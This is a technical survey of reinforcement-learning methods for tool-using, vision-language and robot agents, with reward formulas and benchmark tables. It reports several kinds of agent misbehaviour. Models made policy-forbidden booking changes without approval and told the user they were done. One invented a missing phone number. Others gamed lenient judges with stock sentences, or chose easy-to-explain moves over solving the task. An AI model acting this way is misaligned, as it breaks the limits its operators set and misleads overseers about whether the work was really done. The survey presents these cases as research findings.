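An agent that has learned to avoid repeated failures can still make calls that would go through but shouldn't be made. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) first measured this problem in Qwen3-8B. When a call was appropriate, the model picked the right function 97–98% of the time. When the user had left out a required value, 95% of its responses noted the gap, but only 65% asked the user. In one case, the model ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for a phone number, then called the tool with "+1234567890".

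In the file-lock experiment, the model's actions mostly followed the plan in its reasoning. Here the plan was right, but the model sometimes acted against it.

StateAlign trains on situations that look alike but require different actions. A change to a hotel booking could produce these five:

| What the assistant has | Right next step |
|---|---|
| The booking number, the new date and a tool for changing bookings | Change the booking |
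| The booking number and the tool, but no new date | Ask the user for the date |
| A description ("my Lyon hotel in May"), the new date and a search tool | Look up the booking number |
| All the details, but no tool that can change a booking | Say that it can't make the change |
| A tool result confirming that the booking has moved | Tell the user and stop |

Lu and colleagues built about 30,000 examples by editing existing records of tool use. To create the second situation, for instance, a larger model rewrites the user's message as if the user had forgotten the date. About 55% of the examples belong to a pair in which only one situation calls for immediate action. In two existing training sets, acting directly is right about 87% of the time, so training on them does little to teach a model restraint.

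During training, the agent plays out a short interaction with recorded replies. If it has everything it needs, it earns a reward of 1 for changing the booking straight away. If it first has to ask for the date, it earns 0.8 for asking and then making the right change, or 0.4 if it also makes an unnecessary call. If it makes the change before asking, the attempt ends with a reward of 0, even if it guessed the date correctly. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages.

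### Scoring the same words in two situations

The outcome reward gives the whole response one score, although a response can contain both "the user hasn't given a date" and "it's probably 14 May". StateAlign adds a score for each token. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the token's probability in the current situation and in its paired one:

r = log P(token | current situation) − log P(token | paired situation), limited to between −1 and 1

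Suppose the current situation lacks the date and the paired situation includes it. If "hasn't" has probability 0.30 in the current situation and 0.15 in the paired one, its score is log 2, or +0.69. If "14" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, its score is −1.39, which the limit raises to −1. A token that is equally likely in both situations scores 0. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. This objective has a weight of 0.1 relative to the outcome objective.

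For each situation, the frozen model is also given a short description of the right course of action, such as asking for the date and then making the change. The agent being trained never sees this description. The method therefore works only if the right action is known in advance, much as the information-gain rewards required the true answer. But it still provides a training signal when all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward.

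### What the pairs and the contrast contribute

Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks. BFCL tests multi-turn tool use. *ToolSandbox* (2024) runs the agent's calls in a Python environment with a persistent state and a simulated user, and scores how closely the interaction matches a set of milestones while avoiding "minefields", events that must not happen. When2Call tests the choice between calling, asking and declining. The last two columns come from SimpleToolHalluBench, which measures how often a model hallucinates a tool call when it has no tool or only an irrelevant one, so lower is better there. All rows use Qwen3-8B:

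| Training | BFCL | ToolSandbox | When2Call | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| ToolRL | 48.9 | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 31.1 |
| AWM | 46.6 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| LoopTool | 53.1 | 76.9 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 28.4 |
| Single-step GRPO, original data | 47.2 | 73.7 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| Single-step GRPO, five situations | 51.9 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
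| Outcome reward only, five situations | 53.0 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
| Full StateAlign | 55.2 | 79.3 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 25.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the examples. With the same simple training, switching to examples of the five situations raised the BFCL score by 4.7 points and cut hallucinated calls in both columns. Adding the token scores to the outcome reward raised the BFCL score by another 2.2 points and reduced hallucinated calls when no tool was available from 62.2% to 56.1%. Single-step GRPO had already reached 55.6%, so at this size the token scores mainly undid harm from the outcome training.

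They helped more at other sizes, cutting hallucinated calls when no tool was available from 54.7% to 44.1% for the 4B model and from 56.9% to 45.0% for the 14B model. These models gained 1.4 and 0.5 points on BFCL, which is small enough to be chance. StateAlign also improved two models from other families. For Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinated calls when no tool was available fell from 72.6% to 15.7%.

Even after training, the 8B model hallucinated a call more than half the time when it had no tools. The 14B model did slightly worse than before training when it had only an irrelevant tool (22.6%, up from 20.7%), and AWM beat it on BFCL, 55.5 to 54.8. When the 8B model noted that a value was missing, it asked for the value 83.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% before training and 80.6% for LoopTool. After deciding to ask or do something else first, it made the call anyway in 4.5% of cases, down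 from 17.4%.

StateAlign also recovers better when an error message names a missing condition. In a simulated car, the engine wouldn't start until the doors were locked. The untrained model reported this and asked whether to lock them. The trained model locked them, tried again, learned that it also had to press the brake pedal, did so and started the engine. After errors of this kind, it completed 92.3% of turns, up from 80.5%. Such persistence is useful when a technical step is missing but dangerous when a rule forbids the action, and the five situations don't include missing permission.

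### Finding the right calendar

An agent may know that it should look something up and still fail to find the right thing. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) illustrates this grounding problem with results from Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools. Agents granted Alice access to Bob's project calendar 89% of the time when the task gave the calendar's identifier, but only 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

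The final call is the same in both versions, so the drop comes from having to work out that "Bob's project calendar" means "bob-projects", not "bob-development" or "bob-personal". If the agents were equally good at the rest of the task, they found the right identifier about 46% of the time (0.41 ÷ 0.89). Some took the first match without checking it, while others looked up the same calendar repeatedly or invented an identifier. Turing doesn't name the models or give the number of trials, so these figures are only a rough guide.

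Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls. In 51%, the agent had chosen the right tool but given it the wrong arguments. In 23%, it had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18%, it had made the right call in the wrong order. Constrained output could prevent some argument errors, such as a missing field, but it can't stop an agent from sharing the wrong one of Bob's calendars, because that call is valid.

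### Requests based on a mistaken belief

Sometimes a request refers to the right things, but the user is wrong about the situation. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees the error "ModuleNotFoundError" and asks an assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it does not fix the error. The request is evidence of what the user believes, and only indirect evidence of the computer's state.

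In a sample of real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. Agents recognized the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write out the user's likely belief and relevant background before proposing a solution. The reward was

0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × user profile + 0.4 × solution

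On test cases with ten turns of conversation, the solution score rose in all four subject areas:

| Area | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 47.5 | 58.3 |
| Culture | 24.8 | 33.8 |
| Software engineering | 25.7 | 33.7 |
| Education | 28.5 | 38.7 |

The training data contained no examples from the culture area, so the model seems to have learned something that applies beyond the subjects it was trained on. The gains were only 3 to 6 points when there was no earlier conversation, which makes sense because a single request contains little evidence about what the user believes.

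It is less clear that rewarding the belief caused the gains, because there is no comparison with a model trained only on the solution score. A separate test supports the general idea, since giving models the user's true belief and profile generally improved their solutions, and giving them another user's made the solutions worse. But the weights on the scores could be better. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a response that describes the user perfectly but solves nothing earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 earned by one that only solves the problem. BASIS also grades written proposals, so the assistant never has to check the computer or carry out the fix.

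### Rewards that check the records

ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, grades an assistant on the changes it makes to a company's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records. The assistant reads the company's policy, talks to a simulated user who reveals some facts only when asked, and calls tools that change the records. A program then runs several checks on the final records, and the reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

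These checks cover unwanted changes as well as required ones. Turing's sample check for Calendar Gym, by contrast, only tests whether Alice has access to Bob's project calendar, so an agent that gave her access to all of Bob's calendars would pass. Turing's sample training reward gives about 1 for every successful call, so listing the same calendars ten times scores higher than finishing the task in three calls.

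*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveler who wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveler it was done. All the tool calls in those attempts worked. After 50 steps of GRPO on tasks outside the benchmark, with the checks as the reward, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

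The trained model also succeeded more often overall, so it did not leave the booking alone simply because it had learned to avoid making any changes. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Its average was slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's (58.3%), although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, but Li and colleagues put its rate of succeeding in all 20 attempts at only 47.5%. That rate matters more than the average to a company that handles the same request every day.

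On average, 80% of failed attempts involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search that the agent didn't recover from. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the call had worked. In only 10% of failed attempts, the agent successfully made a change but it was the wrong one.

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because it doesn't indicate which action caused a failure. It can also be rare: if an agent passes each of a task's five checks 90% of the time, independently, it earns the reward only 59% of the time. The checking software can also fail. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a painting project in which timeouts scored 0, so training penalized the model for faults in the software. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the group.

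The final records also don't show how the agent reached its decision. An assistant that reads another customer's file but changes nothing leaves the records correct. So does one that changes a booking without checking the policy, if that booking happens not to need approval. StateAlign gives this lucky guess 0 because its reward depends on the order of the steps. A reward based only on the final records gives the guess full reward on all 20 attempts at the same task. To teach the agent to check the policy, the task set has to include nearly identical bookings that do need approval.

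## VAGEN: agents that see images instead of text

An assistant that manages bookings reads their status as text, but an agent that gets a picture must first work out what is in it and where, and a mistake here affects everything it does next. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to put this step into words. Such a model has a vision encoder, a network that turns images into tokens the language model can read. At every turn, the agent writes what it sees and what its action will change, and part of its reward depends on whether these statements are true.

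### One turn on a frozen lake

In FrozenLake, one of the five tasks, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It has three turns and can make up to three moves in each. In this map, P is the player, G the goal and O a hole:

```
_ _ _ G
O _ _ _
_ _ O _
_ P _ _
```

The agent gets a picture of the grid, without the letters. A good first turn has four parts:

1. Description: the goal is above and to the right of the player, and there is a hole diagonally up and to the right.
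2. Reasoning: go up two rows before turning right.
3. Prediction: the player will be in the second row, with the goal still above and to the right.
4. Action: up, up, right.

A perception error makes the model's description wrong, so the model can fail even when its reasoning and prediction are sound. For example, if the description places the lower hole one square too far to the right, "right, up, up" looks safe, but the second move lands in the hole.

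A prediction error occurs in the third part. The model may see both holes correctly, choose "up, right, up" and predict that this route avoids the hole, although the second move again lands in it. Prediction errors that don't end the game are easier to correct, because the next picture shows where the player is and the agent writes a new description every turn.

Perception errors can also grow in later steps. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested models that write code to play games from images. In the game Knife Hit, perception was 74% accurate, but the code interface built on it was only 3% accurate. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of a Pac-Man agent, reports that uncertainty about what an action will do can remain even when the agent no longer has to transcribe the image.

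### Five formats and a reward for true descriptions

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with PPO. They compared five formats for what it writes each turn:

- NoThink: only the action
- FreeThink: any reasoning, then the action
- StateEstimation: a description, reasoning and the action
- TransitionModeling: reasoning, a prediction and the action
- WorldModeling: a description, reasoning, a prediction and the action

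The agent earns a reward of 0.5 per turn for keeping to the format and, in most tasks, 10 for completing the task. The full method, VAGEN-Full, uses the WorldModeling format and gives additional rewards of up to 0.5 for a correct description and 0.5 for a correct prediction.

To check the text, the researchers first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, but it missed fine spatial detail. They then had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the text with the simulator's true state, written in sentences such as "the target is above and on the right side of the player". In some cases the model answers yes or no, and in others it turns the agent's text into a list of positions, which a program scores against the true list. Like Agent-BRACE, this method needs a simulator that can reveal the true state during training. Unlike Agent-BRACE's claims, VAGEN's descriptions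 have no labels for uncertainty.

The yes-or-no judge is lenient. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, a description passes if it includes at least one relation between two objects and what it says is correct. In FrozenLake, the judge's instructions mention holes, but the final rule requires only the right direction to the goal. The agent that misplaced the hole could therefore still earn the full 0.5 for its description.

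### Bi-Level GAE

The simpler version, VAGEN-Base, adds up the task rewards and assigns the total to the last token of the attempt. A reward for a good description in the first turn would then be mixed with the results of all later turns. Bi-Level GAE separates the turns by applying generalized advantage estimation twice, first between turns and then between the tokens of each turn.

For turn t, with reward rₜ, let Vₜ be the value estimate just after the agent has written its answer:

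δₜ = rₜ + γ_turn Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Advₜ = δₜ + γ_turn λ_turn Advₜ₊₁

After the last turn, the later terms are zero. Within the turn, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, token i gets

δₜ,ᵢ = γ_token V(after token i) − V(before token i)

Advₜ,ᵢ = δₜ,ᵢ + γ_token λ_token Advₜ,ᵢ₊₁

The last token of the turn simply receives Advₜ, and the second formula passes it back to the earlier tokens.

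Suppose the agent on the lake describes the grid correctly in turn 1 and moves up, up, right, but wrongly predicts that it will end up directly below the goal. Ignoring a small penalty for unfinished steps, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In turn 2 it gets everything right and reaches the goal, for 10 + 1.5 = 11.5. Let the value estimates be 8 after the first answer and 11 after the second, with γ_turn = 0.9 and the other factors equal to 1:

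Adv₂ = 11.5 − 11 = 0.5

Adv₁ = 1 + 0.9 × 11 − 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.35

To keep the second stage short, treat each part of the first answer as a single token and leave out the reasoning:

| Part of the first answer | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (correct) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 + 3.05 = 3.55 |
| Prediction (wrong) | 7.5 | 7.2 | −0.3 + 3.35 = 3.05 |
| Action | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.35 |

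The wrong prediction gets slightly less credit than the rest, but training still reinforces it because the turn went well.

The value Vₜ already reflects the chosen action, so the turn's advantage measures only how much better things went than expected after that choice. With a perfect value estimate, it would average zero for good and bad actions alike. Credit for choosing well therefore has to come from the rise in value while the agent writes, such as the 0.8 at the action. The formula in the main text drops that 0.8 because it replaces the last token's own change with Adv₁. The paper's pseudocode adds the two, which gives the action 4.15 and seems to be the better version. The difference is probably small in practice, because the last token is usually a marker that closes the answer.

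In *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each token a weighted average of a turn advantage and an ordinary token advantage. They prove that the two advantages yield the same policy gradient on average if the discount for a turn equals the token discount applied once per token in that turn. Their method averaged 91% success across five environments. They also describe how untrained agents repeat an action that has just failed when the image stays the same, a habit that better credit assignment between turns should help correct.

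### Results on the five tasks

Besides playing FrozenLake and Sokoban, the agent has to find objects in a simulated home from a first-person view (Navigation), move objects with a simulated robot arm (PrimitiveSkill) and write code that redraws a picture (SVG Reconstruction). The limit on each attempt ranges from two to four turns. The FrozenLake and Sokoban pictures show the whole board, so the difficulty is reading the picture. In Navigation, the agent also has to turn and move to see what is out of view.

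| Version | PrimitiveSkill | Navigation | FrozenLake | Sokoban | SVG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, no training | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| NoThink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| FreeThink | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| StateEstimation | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| TransitionModeling | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
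| WorldModeling (VAGEN-Base) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| VAGEN-Full | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The averages mix two kinds of score. The first four columns are success rates, but the SVG column measures how similar two images are, and even the untrained model gets 0.54 there. Without the SVG column, the averages are 0.13 for the untrained model, 0.83 for VAGEN-Full and 0.73 for GPT-5.

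Most of VAGEN's lead over GPT-5 comes from the robot arm, where GPT-5 never managed to put an apple in a drawer and close it. GPT-5 was ahead on FrozenLake and SVG. The small model had practiced these tasks and GPT-5 had not, so the comparison doesn't support Stanford AI Lab's conclusion that training in explicit world modeling is more effective than simply making models larger. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, well behind current ones.

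### What the format, the reward and the advantage method contribute

Rows two to six of the table differ only in format. WorldModeling beats FreeThink by 9 points on average, but half of that gain comes from the drawer subtask, where success rose from 0 to 0.88. The robot arm scores are all multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight test cases per subtask. The 12-point gain on Navigation is better evidence for the format. On Sokoban, free reasoning didn't help. StateEstimation scored zero even on the robot subtasks that FreeThink always completed, which looks more like a failed training run than the effect of describing the scene.

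Going from VAGEN-Base to VAGEN-Full adds another 6 points, mostly from Sokoban. According to VAGEN's *Algorithm Configurations*, this step turns on per-turn rewards, the description reward and Bi-Level GAE all at once. Wang and colleagues also tested the description reward and Bi-Level GAE separately, but they report the results mainly as training curves. The description reward alone helped consistently. Bi-Level GAE alone sometimes helped a lot, but it made training unstable where intermediate rewards were rare or inaccurate.

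The few final scores are mixed. On Sokoban, adding Bi-Level GAE to FreeThink raised success from 0.39 to 0.62 in one comparison but left it at 0.43 in another. FreeThink alone scored 0.57 on Sokoban in the main table, so its score varies between experiments by almost as much as the full method improves it. SVG drawing has no changing world to predict, so the full method added only Bi-Level GAE, and the score went from 0.78 to 0.79. The full method also helps some models more than others. On Sokoban, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.63 to 0.92 but InternVL3-2B only from 0.36 to 0.39.

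### Sentences, symbols or coordinates

The description can take several forms. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary sentences, a grid of symbols like the map above, and a structured list of coordinates:

| Form of the description | Sokoban | FrozenLake | PrimitiveSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

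Describing the state in sentences worked best in the grid games. The model can write "The box is to the right of the player" after a rough reading of the picture, but it has to count rows and columns to give coordinates. Symbols are compact, but the model has to learn to match each one to what it shows in the picture.

In the robot arm task, the prompt already gives the coordinates of every object, but not the names. The agent only has to match each position to an object in the picture, and it needs the numbers to move the arm anyway. Coordinates are therefore a natural choice, but there is little evidence that they work better. The difference between 0.91 and 0.94 amounts to one test case in one subtask. Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they call structured formats "essential" for precise manipulation.

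### Earning the reward without using the description

An agent could earn the description reward without acting on a good description. It could write something that satisfies the judge but isn't really about the current picture, or describe the picture correctly and then ignore the description when choosing an action.

Wang and colleagues observed the first problem. The agents' descriptions were varied early in training but later settled into stock sentences. In FrozenLake, the agent often wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift marks the goal), even on turns when the player ended up elsewhere. The judge's rules encourage this by accepting any prediction once the player has reached the goal, so the stock sentence earns 0.5 on every winning turn without describing the route. The problem was worse with Bi-Level GAE, which assigns the reward to the text more precisely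 and so makes it easier for the agent to learn what the judge will accept.

To address this, the researchers had a language model convert each description into a list of facts, scored the list against the true state, and subtracted 0.1 when a frequently repeated sentence scored below 0.7. This penalizes false stock sentences but not those that happen to be true.

The rewards may also favor delay. If the game ends at the goal, an agent with perfect text earns 13 by finishing in its second turn and 14.5 by finishing in its third, before discounting and the small penalty for unfinished steps. Wang and colleagues don't report agents stalling, and an agent that waits risks running out of turns.

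They also didn't test whether the action depends on the description, for example by swapping in a false one, as in the file-lock experiment. Higher success with the WorldModeling format doesn't show that it does, since practice in describing may improve the model's internal use of the picture even if the text doesn't affect the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) likewise distinguishes, for robots, between reasoning that improves performance and reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at its action. An experiment on other vision-language models, cited in *FaithEyes* (2026), gives reason to doubt that the action depends on the description, since corrupting those models' visual reasoning steps left their answers nearly unchanged.

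### Checking an action by its effect

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) rewards the agent for actions whose effects it can recognize afterwards. The model reads only its own descriptions from before and after an action and scores each possible action as the cause. The reward is the score of the action it took minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. If the agent tries to move up into a wall, the two descriptions are the same and give no evidence for "up", so the reward is small or negative. On Sokoban, over 95% of this agent's moves had a useful effect, compared with at most about 80% for VAGEN.

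Sokoban success rose from 0.41 with VAGEN-Base to 0.58, and FrozenLake success rose from 0.43 to 0.75. But Wang and colleagues had reported 0.61 and 0.71 for the same baseline, so on Sokoban the new method is no better than VAGEN's original result. Agents could exploit this reward too. When the model could see its earlier action in the history, it could copy that action without examining the change, and Sokoban success was only 0.39. When Liu and colleagues gave the reward too much weight, success halved to 0.29 as the agent learned to make moves that were easy to explain instead of solving the puzzle.

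Accurate descriptions don't make an agent explore. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *What You Think is What You See* that an agent may learn to describe a dead end perfectly without trying another path. Their method compares the model's internal representation of its prediction with the next image and gives a bonus when the two differ. VAGEN rewards correct predictions, while this bonus leads the agent to places where its predictions are still wrong, and training then improves them. Adding the bonus to VAGEN-Full raised the average over the five tasks from 0.81 to 0.86.

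### Seeing better or using the picture better

Training could improve the vision encoder or how the language model uses the encoder's output. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, examined the internals of the same 3-billion-parameter model while they trained it with GRPO. Its success rate rose from 16% to 78% on FrozenLake and from 13% to 80% on Sokoban. It also improved by up to about 11 points at answering questions about single pictures, although it had not been trained on those questions. Supervised training on expert attempts brought no such improvement.

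On FrozenLake, a probe that counted holes from the vision encoder's output was between 66% and 69% accurate throughout training. The accuracy of a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to about 92%. The language model got better at using the encoder's output, even though the information in that output had hardly changed.

Attention to image tokens also grew, though only by about 5%. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the untrained model and added a constant to its attention on image tokens. Its accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, and at counting boxes in Sokoban from 25.0% to 27.9%. More attention to the picture seems to explain part of the improvement in answering questions. The test didn't measure whether the model also played better.

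Even after training, the model counted the holes correctly in at most about 40% of pictures, although it won most of its games. It can win despite miscounting because a hole far from its route doesn't affect which move is best.

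## Robots trained on their own attempts: the π*0.6 system

A real robot has no simulator to provide the true state or reset the scene after a failed attempt. The robotics company Physical Intelligence nevertheless trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, partly by having them practice. Its π\*0.6 model, announced in November 2025, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

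### SayCan: a useful skill that can work now

Some earlier systems used a language model only to choose among skills the robot already had. In SayCan, introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a language model scores how well each skill fits the request, and a value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its undiscounted value is its probability of success, so reinforcement learning can estimate that probability.

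Suppose someone asks a robot to wipe up a spill, and the sponge is in a closed drawer:

| Skill | Fits the request | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Open the drawer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the door | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Using the product of the two scores, the robot opens the drawer. With the language model's score alone it would reach for the sponge, and with the value function's alone it would go to the door. Once the drawer is open, picking up the sponge might have a 0.85 chance of success, which raises its product to 0.51 and makes it the next choice. The value function thus links the words "pick up the sponge" to the situations in which this robot can do it. Unlike an action mask, it gives a graded estimate, and nobody has to write down when each skill is available.

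The method still depends on the language model to identify opening a drawer as a sensible step toward wiping a table. It also can't improve the skills themselves, so if the robot grips the sponge badly, a better choice of skill won't help.

### From images to movements

A VLA produces the movement directly, so it needs no list of skills. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it to output robot actions.

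π\*0.6 controls two arms. It receives images from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first writes the next subtask, for example "pick up the coffee cup". (No reward depends on whether this text is accurate, as it did for VAGEN's descriptions.) A separate part of the network, the action expert, then generates a short series of joint and gripper commands, 50 for each second of movement. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a movement.

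Most VLAs learn by imitating people who operate the robot remotely. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains why this often produces a robot that succeeds half the time but seldom one that succeeds every time. A slightly misplaced gripper puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound.

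### Demonstrations, attempts and corrections

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a training method that supplements demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and corrections from human operators. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of one target task. Next, the robot attempted that task by itself, and people labeled each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watched and took over when something went wrong.

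These corrections start from the robot's own mistakes, so they teach it how to recover from situations that a skilled demonstrator rarely enters. They are less useful for small improvements. An operator can step in when the robot is holding a box badly, but interrupting the robot is disruptive and a poor way to make each movement a little faster. The robot has to learn such improvements from its own attempts.

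After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected for the task so far. They started from the general pre-trained model each time, because continuing from the last round's model risked gradual drift.

### Different credit for a slip and a recovery

RECAP's reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, so the value for an attempt that will succeed is minus the number of steps left. The value function is a second, smaller vision-language model that learns from complete attempts to predict how each one will turn out from the current images and the instruction.

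To score an action during training on the target task, RECAP looks 50 steps, or one second, ahead:

Adv = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(one second later) − V(now)

The first term is −50 unless the attempt ends within that second. The advantage is zero if the robot gets exactly one second closer to finishing, and positive if it gets more than one second closer.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, the conference version of the paper, show an attempt in which the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt. The robot then recovers, folds the shirt again and succeeds. With invented numbers, the credit might look like this:

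| Second | What the robot does | Steps left, before | Steps left, after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folds at the usual pace | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| 2 | Crumples the shirt | 950 | 1,500 | −600 |
| 3 | Quickly spreads the shirt out | 1,500 | 1,350 | +100 |
| 4 | Pauses | 1,350 | 1,350 | −50 |

GRPO with an outcome reward would give all four seconds the same advantage. RECAP assigns them separate advantages, so the recovery gets credit even though the robot is still further from finishing than it was before the slip.

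Assigning credit is harder when a mistake shows its effect later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and later can't insert it into the machine. With a one-second window, the grasp gets a low advantage only if the value estimate falls as soon as the robot holds the portafilter that way. The value function can learn to lower its estimate at that point from earlier attempts in which the same grasp led to problems.

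But it can do so only if the problem is visible. Amin and colleagues assume for simplicity that the current observation contains everything that matters, and acknowledge that this isn't always true. If two situations look the same to the cameras, the value function gives both the same estimate, much as GiGPO treated agents with and without the hot mug as if they were in the same situation.

### Advantage as an instruction

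Flow matching doesn't readily provide the action probabilities that PPO compares. PPO also works best with attempts from the current policy, and a robot can't produce a new batch every few updates.

RECAP instead converts each advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and adds it to the model's input. The model then learns by ordinary imitation from all the data, good and bad. Once deployed, it always receives "Advantage: positive". During training on the target task, the researchers usually set the advantage threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% did. They labeled every human correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage.

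Bayes' rule shows why this can improve on the behavior in the data. Suppose the robot used a fast grasp 20% of the time and a slow one 80% of the time, and that 70% of the fast grasps and 10% of the slow ones were labeled positive. Among the positive examples, the share of fast grasps is

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.64

A model that imitates the positive examples will therefore use the fast grasp 64% of the time.

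The weakness is that the label omits the size of the advantage. Suppose the fast grasp saves a second in 70% of cases and drops the portafilter in the other 30%. It would still get a positive label 70% of the time, and training would favor it. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of conditioning improves the policy, but the proof concerns an action's true average advantage, not the estimate from a single attempt. In the conference version, they add that their threshold and labeling rules worked in practice but may not be the best.

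The π*0.6 paper compares RECAP on the T-shirt task with PPO and with a method that imitates high-advantage actions more strongly than others, using the same robot data for all three. RECAP folded far more items per hour, while the other two improved little, if at all, on the model trained with demonstrations. This is good evidence for RECAP when the data come from a mixture of people and older policies, but it doesn't show how PPO would do with a steady supply of new attempts.

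### Speed and failures

The researchers trained a separate specialist for each task. The number of attempts was small compared with the simulated games:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Result after RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of 2 rounds | none | success above 90%, about 50% more items per hour |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
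| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | success above 90%, throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of 2 rounds | 360 in each round | about 90% success at folding and at labeling, throughput about doubled |

Throughput is the number of successes per hour. The diverse laundry policy trained on 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured it only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second.

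The gains are relative to a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the same task. That model's pre-training had already used advantage labels, and Amin and colleagues report that it did better than a model trained only by imitation. The full gain over pure imitation is therefore probably larger.

It is less clear how much of the espresso gain came from speed. If failures halved and the final success rate is about 90%, the earlier rate was about 80%, so most of the doubled throughput must have come from working faster. But Physical Intelligence's announcement says the espresso success rate more than doubled, which would mean the earlier model failed more than half the time. The two descriptions can't both be right if they use the same baseline.

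Another test targeted a specific mistake. The researchers laid out an orange T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier model fold it incorrectly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a particular mistake, though it may need human corrections to do so.

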